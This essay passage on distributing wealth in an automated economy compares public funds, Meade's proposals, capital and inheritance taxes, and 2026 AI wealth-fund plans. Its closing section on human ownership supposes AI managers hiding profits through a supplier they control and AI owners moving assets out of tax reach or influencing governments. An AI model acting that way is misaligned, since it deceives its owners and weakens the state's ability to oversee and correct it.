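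A higher return does not let the fund pay out more if growth rises by at least as much. If automation brought a return of 31% and growth of 30%, the fund would earn $62,000 a head but could safely pay only $2,000. With a 5% return and 1% growth, the same fund could safely pay $8,000.

The payment would not stay small for long, since at 30% growth it would overtake the slow economy's payment within six years. The first few years would be the problem, because people who had just lost their wages would most need money then. The fund could pay 10% a year for five years, starting at $20,000, and then return to 1%. That would permanently reduce its share of all capital by about 30%.

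Alaska and Norway aim to protect their funds' purchasing power, which is easier than keeping a constant share of all capital. Alaska's fund returned 8.08% a year over the past decade. At that return, if it paid out 5% a year and received no new money, it would grow by about 3% a year. If the economy's capital grew by 8% a year, the fund's share would halve in about 15 years. Both funds have received new oil money, which lets them pay out more without shrinking. In an automated economy, taxes on other owners could provide the new money instead.

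### Sale, membership and children

| Scheme | What a member holds | Can members sell? | How children join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech and Russian vouchers | Shares in a company or fund | Yes | By inheritance or purchase |
| Alaska Native corporations | Shares in one region's or village's company | Only if shareholders vote to allow it | By gift, inheritance or a shareholder vote |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | A yearly payment | No | By birth or residence |
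| Norway's fund | Public spending, with no personal claim | No | By birth or residence |

A ban on sales keeps people from losing their stake, but it also ties them to the assets in it. Alaska Native shareholders told the GAO that their equity had little value to them because they could not sell it. They also have no share price to judge their managers by. Norwegians cannot sell their place in Norway's fund either, but they are not tied to fixed assets because the fund buys and sells shares all over the world.

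Governments can cut payments from a common fund more easily than they can take individual shares. Walker halved Alaska's dividend without taking anything the law counted as residents' property, whereas a government that wanted to take half of someone's shares would usually have to pay for them. But individual shares that people can inherit become unequal. At Cook Inlet, another regional corporation, one board member has only three shares, and her quarterly dividend is sometimes just $20.

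Membership by descent excludes newcomers, although the Native corporations let people whom shareholders adopted as children hold and vote shares. Granting membership to all residents would admit newcomers but divide the fund among more people. If the population grew by 1% a year, the $188,000 payment in the table would fall to about $114,000. A country with a large fund per head might therefore become reluctant to accept immigrants.

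If shares end at death and the population is constant, each death frees enough shares for one birth, so children can join without permanently increasing the number of shares. Most of the Native corporations' new shares return to the corporation when the holder dies. The original 100 shares pass to heirs, so at Bristol Bay some descendants will have 20 new shares plus whatever they inherit, while others will have only the 20.

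In all these schemes, existing members can change the rules. A majority of a Native corporation's shareholders could still vote to allow the sale of shares, and a generation short of money might do so. Children born afterwards would have had no vote and would have no claim on the buyers.

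## Taxes and ownership rules proposed for an automated economy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) asked what a country should do if automation made most workers' labour worth little. Wages guide employers to use labour where it adds most, but they also determine workers' living standards. If machines make labour plentiful, a wage low enough to keep everyone in work may be too low to live on, and nearly all the output goes to property owners.

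According to Meade's figures for Britain in 1959, the 5% of people with the highest incomes received about 66% of all income from property but only 17% of all earnings. Earnings made up 85% of total income, so this group received 24% of the total. By the same arithmetic, they would receive 29% if earnings fell to 75% of total income, and 66% if earnings fell to nothing.

### Meade's four answers

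Meade feared a country with a few enormously rich owners and a mass of people competing to be their butlers and kitchen maids. He compared four ways to avoid it.

In a trade-union state, unions or the law force wages up, so employers hire fewer people. If the minimum wage covers only some industries, workers who can't find jobs in those industries move to the others and push down pay there. If it covers every industry, those workers are unemployed. Capping everyone's hours would share out the remaining jobs but also stop people from doing work that others would gladly pay for. Neither higher wages nor shorter hours would help under full automation.

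In a welfare state, wages fall as far as they must, and the government taxes high incomes to support everyone else. Meade preferred this, but thought the necessary tax rates would discourage work and risk-taking. People without property would also depend on an employer or public office for their income, while property owners who fell out with either could live on their capital for a time.

In a property-owning democracy, citizens hold roughly equal private fortunes and live partly on the returns. In a socialist state, the government owns the property and pays everyone an equal dividend. Meade distinguished owning property from managing it. In the early 1960s, British public bodies ran about 42% of the country's physical property, worth £21 billion, but they owed private lenders £28 billion, so the state's net wealth was negative.

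Meade wanted a mixture of public and private property. Income from public property lets a government keep taxes low, while private property gives people an independence that a dividend does not. He could not say what the best balance was. Full automation would weaken his worry about high taxes, since there would be no need to encourage work, but not his argument about independence.

### Taxing large fortunes

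Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital to keep the wealth of the richest and thriftiest families from growing faster than everyone else's. The main drawback is slower economic growth. In rich countries today, growth comes mostly from better technology, so a lower saving rate makes a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. But if robots build robots, growth is roughly the return on capital multiplied by the saving rate, so a lower saving rate would slow growth permanently.

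Suppose assets earn 10% a year and owners save 90% of their income, so the economy grows by 9% a year. If the government takes 20% of the returns and people spend the proceeds, growth falls to 7.2%. After 50 years of continuous compounding, the economy is 37 times its original size instead of 90 times.

Meade proposed saving the revenue. If a government invested everything it collected, it would replace the private saving lost to the tax, and growth would stay close to 9%. But people without wages would then have to wait for their money. Trammell and Patel think helping the poor to save would offset only part of the loss.

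Albrecht objects that workers would bear the tax as long as wages still matter. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a machine taxed at 20% must earn 6.25% before anyone will build it. Investors stop building machines that would have earned less, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because savers can always spend their money instead of investing it. This is a strong argument against high rates now, but it loses its force once wages are a negligible part of people's income.

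Owners could also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Computer chips lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with 5–10% under the old rule of thumb for equipment, so capital left behind would soon be worth little. Factories without workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

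Mowshowitz thinks that powerful states could enforce a wealth tax on Earth if they wanted to, through capital controls and pressure on smaller countries. In 2010, for example, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel doubt that such threats would keep working, because a tax haven that attracted most of the world's new capital could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Both views can be right, since threats could still work if governments act while the havens are small.

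A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, and landlords cannot move land abroad to avoid it. But nobody would want to own land if the tax were higher than the rent. Natural resources earn at most about 5% of world income, so in a country with an average income of $100,000, a tax that took all of that income would raise about $5,000 a person. Urban land would add something, since people pay to live near one another. The money could support a basic income as the economy grew, but the tax would leave most large fortunes untouched. It might become the main tax much later, if land became scarce.

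### Taxing inheritances and paying grants

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances heavily and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. They expect this to reduce saving by less than a yearly tax would, because people care more about their own future spending than about their heirs'. If the tax took 20% of all inheritances and the government shared the money equally, every child would start with at least a fifth of the average inheritance. For children whose parents owned nothing, this might be the only capital they ever received.

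A tax of this kind can also encourage rich people to spread their wealth, depending on how the government sets the rate. Meade compared four methods:

| What the rate depends on | Effect on a rich giver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the estate | No reason to divide it among more people | One heir can still receive everything left after tax |
| Size of each gift or legacy | Saves tax by making many small gifts | The gifts can all go to people who are already rich |
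| Wealth of the recipient | Saves tax by giving to poorer people | Penalises recipients who have saved |
| Everything the recipient has ever been given | Saves tax by giving to people who have received little | The government must record gifts throughout people's lives |

Meade thought the last method would discourage work and saving the least. He included gifts between living people in the tax because the rich could otherwise avoid it by giving their money away before they died.

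Mowshowitz objects that the very rich may stop dying, and perpetual trusts already have no natural end. Meade suggested restricting trusts whose trustees choose the beneficiaries, taxing them when they pay out, or charging them a high fixed rate when they are set up. A trust that reinvests everything would never pay a tax on payouts, and a single charge would only delay its growth. A government could instead charge trusts and ageless owners every 30 years, as if an owner had died. But a 60% charge every 30 years reduces a fortune by about as much as a 3% yearly tax, so owners would have the same reasons to save less or move away.

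### Rules about spending

Trammell and Patel also suggest extending to individuals the minimum spending rule that already applies to American foundations. If everyone had to spend at least 40% of a 10% return, no fortune could grow by more than 6% a year, and the fortune of a family that wanted to save 90% of its return would no longer outgrow that of a family that saved 60%. They describe the rule as a rather clumsy 100% tax on saving above a limit. It would slow the whole economy, and owners might try to count investments such as research as spending.

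Mowshowitz expects a minimum spending rate to cause enormous waste, as owners use up resources simply to comply. The waste would be smaller if gifts to people with few assets counted as spending, since an owner with nothing left to buy could give the money away. Trammell and Patel would also consider a maximum spending rate, to stop poorer families from using up assets that their descendants would need.

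A flat consumption tax with its revenue paid out equally would interfere less with saving. With a 25% tax and average spending of $60,000 a person, the average person would pay $15,000 and everyone would receive $15,000. Someone who spent $20,000 would gain $10,000, and someone who spent $1 million would lose $235,000. Saving would not reduce the bill, because money saved now would face the same rate when its owner spent it. But if people expected a later government to cut the rate, they would put off spending.

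The tax would do little to prevent concentrated ownership, since an owner who reinvested everything would pay nothing. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tom Holden thinks inequality in consumption matters more than inequality in wealth. That is reasonable if wealth only buys goods, but large owners can also use it to influence governments. Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that AI systems don't consume as people do. The machines that own assets in the earlier examples spend nothing, so the tax would move money between people and leave the machines' growing share untaxed.

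### Opening up private companies

Taxes would matter less if more people owned the growing assets. The economist Branko Milanovic, in Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025), calculates that 77% of households in advanced and middle-income countries receive at most about $100 per person a year in cash income from capital. Even in Norway, South Korea and China, where this income is most widely spread, about half of households receive almost none. Milanovic favours wider employee share schemes, which he thinks tax breaks would encourage.

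Trammell and Patel focus on the fast-growing private companies that ordinary savers cannot buy into. Governments could let some banks invest deposits more freely, make it easier for companies to go public, or tax private companies more. Banks with more freedom would take more risks, so governments might have to strengthen deposit insurance. Companies also have good reason to stay private, because publishing details of a secret technology can destroy its value. These reforms would do nothing for people without savings, and 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022.

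*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence sell shares to people and governments worldwide. One country might own up to 20% of a company. Some shares could carry 1 vote and others 10 or 1,000, so investors could share in the profits without equal control. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Rival countries would then have less reason to race or resort to sabotage, and influential investors would have a reason to defend everyone's property rights.

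Bostrom compares share ownership with nationalisation by the American government. He puts the Gini coefficient of worldwide stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans shared a nationalised project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be 0.96. This is a good reply to the assumption that nationalisation would be fairer to the world. But an American without savings would do better under nationalisation, and the poorest half of humanity would get almost nothing either way. Bostrom responds that charities and governments could buy shares for the poor, and that taxes on profits would reach more people.

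A commenter on the forum version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would support the plan only if it greatly diluted existing shareholders' holdings, since they could otherwise keep control. The host government's promise not to impose confiscatory taxes is also a problem for anyone who wants to limit inequality, because investors might think Trammell and Patel's capital tax breaks it. Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before superintelligence, but promises made then could be hard to withdraw.

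Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving countries shares in a single AGI project instead of relying on people to buy them. Member countries would invest in the project and ban the most advanced training runs outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and non-members in good standing would also receive equity. People without savings could benefit through their governments, but rival states would first have to sign a treaty and trust one another to keep it.

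### Public funds and the proposals of 2026

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published 13 pages of policy ideas, including automatic safety nets and payments to citizens from AI-driven growth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies would partly finance a national fund, which would buy a wide range of assets and pay the returns directly to Americans. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that the gains might otherwise go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

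Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* criticised the "vague mechanisms" of OpenAI's proposed fund. The size of the companies' contribution would matter most, because a fund with 1% of their shares would barely affect who owned them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as exploratory. OpenAI has since given grants to 14 independent projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

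Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, and an independent commission would oversee the fund, Newsday (2026) reported. About seven in ten Americans supported the idea of such a transfer in a June survey, according to Fortune (2026).

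Sanders estimates the fund's value at nearly $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. The Center Square reported that the fund could pay each person more than $1,000 a year, about 5% of that amount. At 2%, the safe payout rate in the earlier fund example, the payment would be about $400. Every American would become an owner of sorts, but neither payment would be enough to live on.

Critics told The Center Square that the tax would weaken American AI companies and drive them abroad. A company that paid in stock would keep its cash, so it would not have to cut investment immediately. However, founders could start new companies in other countries.

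Meade saw a similar problem in any one-time levy. Owners will keep investing only if they believe the government won't repeat the levy, and they will believe this only if it is so large that the government doesn't need to. Taking half of each company might be enough. But this would miss companies founded later, which could soon be worth more than today's. If the government repeated the levy to include them, investors would expect more levies. Meade therefore preferred a yearly wealth tax that let the state buy assets gradually.

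The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the legal scholars whose article inspired the bill, argues that the public should have a say in the companies as well as revenue from them. Votes would help the public insist on dividends. But a government that owned half of an AI company might hesitate to impose safety rules that reduced its income.

Trammell and Patel think that if people cared only about efficiency, the state might as well own all the capital and let competing AI managers run it, because large pools of capital earn higher returns. Mowshowitz doubts that this would work like a market, because the AIs would pursue different goals depending on who directed them. Everyone would also depend on one government for their income, without the independence that Meade valued in private property. Milanovic suggests a more limited approach, with governments taking stakes in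 technologies that public money helped create.

### Keeping ownership in human hands

None of these measures would keep humans as owners if machines could accumulate assets without limit. Mowshowitz expects AI systems that are allowed to own capital to end up with all of it, even if they respect human property. A legislature could allow only humans to own assets, though Mowshowitz warns that AI systems without property rights would find it difficult to do business. But an AI agent could buy things with a human owner's money, as an employee does for an employer.

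Because companies without human owners could evade such a ban, governments could also require every company to name a human beneficiary and trace each chain of shareholders to its end. Charities and purpose trusts would fail this test, so they would need an exemption, perhaps on the condition that humans run them. The beneficiaries would need the power to replace the company's AI manager and to close the company, or they might be as powerless as the thousand strangers in Bayern's example.

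Even an owner with those powers might never receive any money if the AI manager reinvested all the profits. A cap on retained earnings would force the company to pay out, say, 40% of its profits. Unlike a minimum spending rule, this need not slow growth, because the owners could reinvest the money. Young companies would need an exemption, since they often have to reinvest everything. A dishonest manager could still hide profits by overpaying a supplier it controlled.

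Governments could instead let AI systems own property but tax them on it. Suppose machines and humans each hold half of all wealth, every asset earns 10% a year, and humans spend 3% of their wealth a year while machines spend nothing. A yearly 3% tax on machine wealth, paid to humans, would let humans spend 6% and still keep their half. Total wealth would grow by 7% a year, compared with 8.5% at first without the tax. If the tax began when machines held only 1% of all wealth, it would raise very little but would keep their share at about 1%.

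A ban on AI ownership is simpler to enforce while AI systems own nothing. Property rights with a tax might give powerful AI systems more reason to cooperate, as Assadi, Salib and Goldstein hope. But the tax would fail if AI systems could move their assets where they couldn't be taxed or influence the government that set the rate. Both approaches therefore require people to keep control of the state.

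### Which rules need a treaty, and which cannot wait

| Proposal | Could one country do it alone? | Must it come before full automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Only at modest rates | The agreements must, but high rates can wait |
| Inheritance tax with grants | Mostly, if rich families stay | No, but the grants must start before wages disappear |
| Minimum spending rule | Only if owners cannot easily leave | No |
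| Flat consumption tax | Yes | No |
| Land and resource tax | Yes | No |
| Access to private companies | Yes | Yes, while people can still save from wages |
| Widely held AI companies | The host country could start, but foreigners must trust it | Yes |
| Public wealth fund | Yes, for its own residents | Preferably, while shares are cheaper |
| Human-only ownership | Only for assets within its borders | Yes, before machines own much |
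| AI property rights with a tax | Only for assets that cannot leave | Yes, before machine owners can resist it |

Meade thought countries needed broadly similar policies, though not identical ones, because able people might leave a country that limited large fortunes. Capital is now the bigger worry. A country that let only humans own assets could protect its own land and companies, but machines that owned assets abroad could grow rich enough to put pressure on it.

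The Sanders bill and OpenAI's fund would pay Americans, leaving out people in countries without AI companies, although OpenAI says that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Poor countries have been catching up by bringing better equipment to underused workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace those workers. Natural resources would help some countries, but foreigners own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's. Without shares in foreign companies or payments from richer countries, a government with little capital of its own would have almost nothing to tax or distribute.
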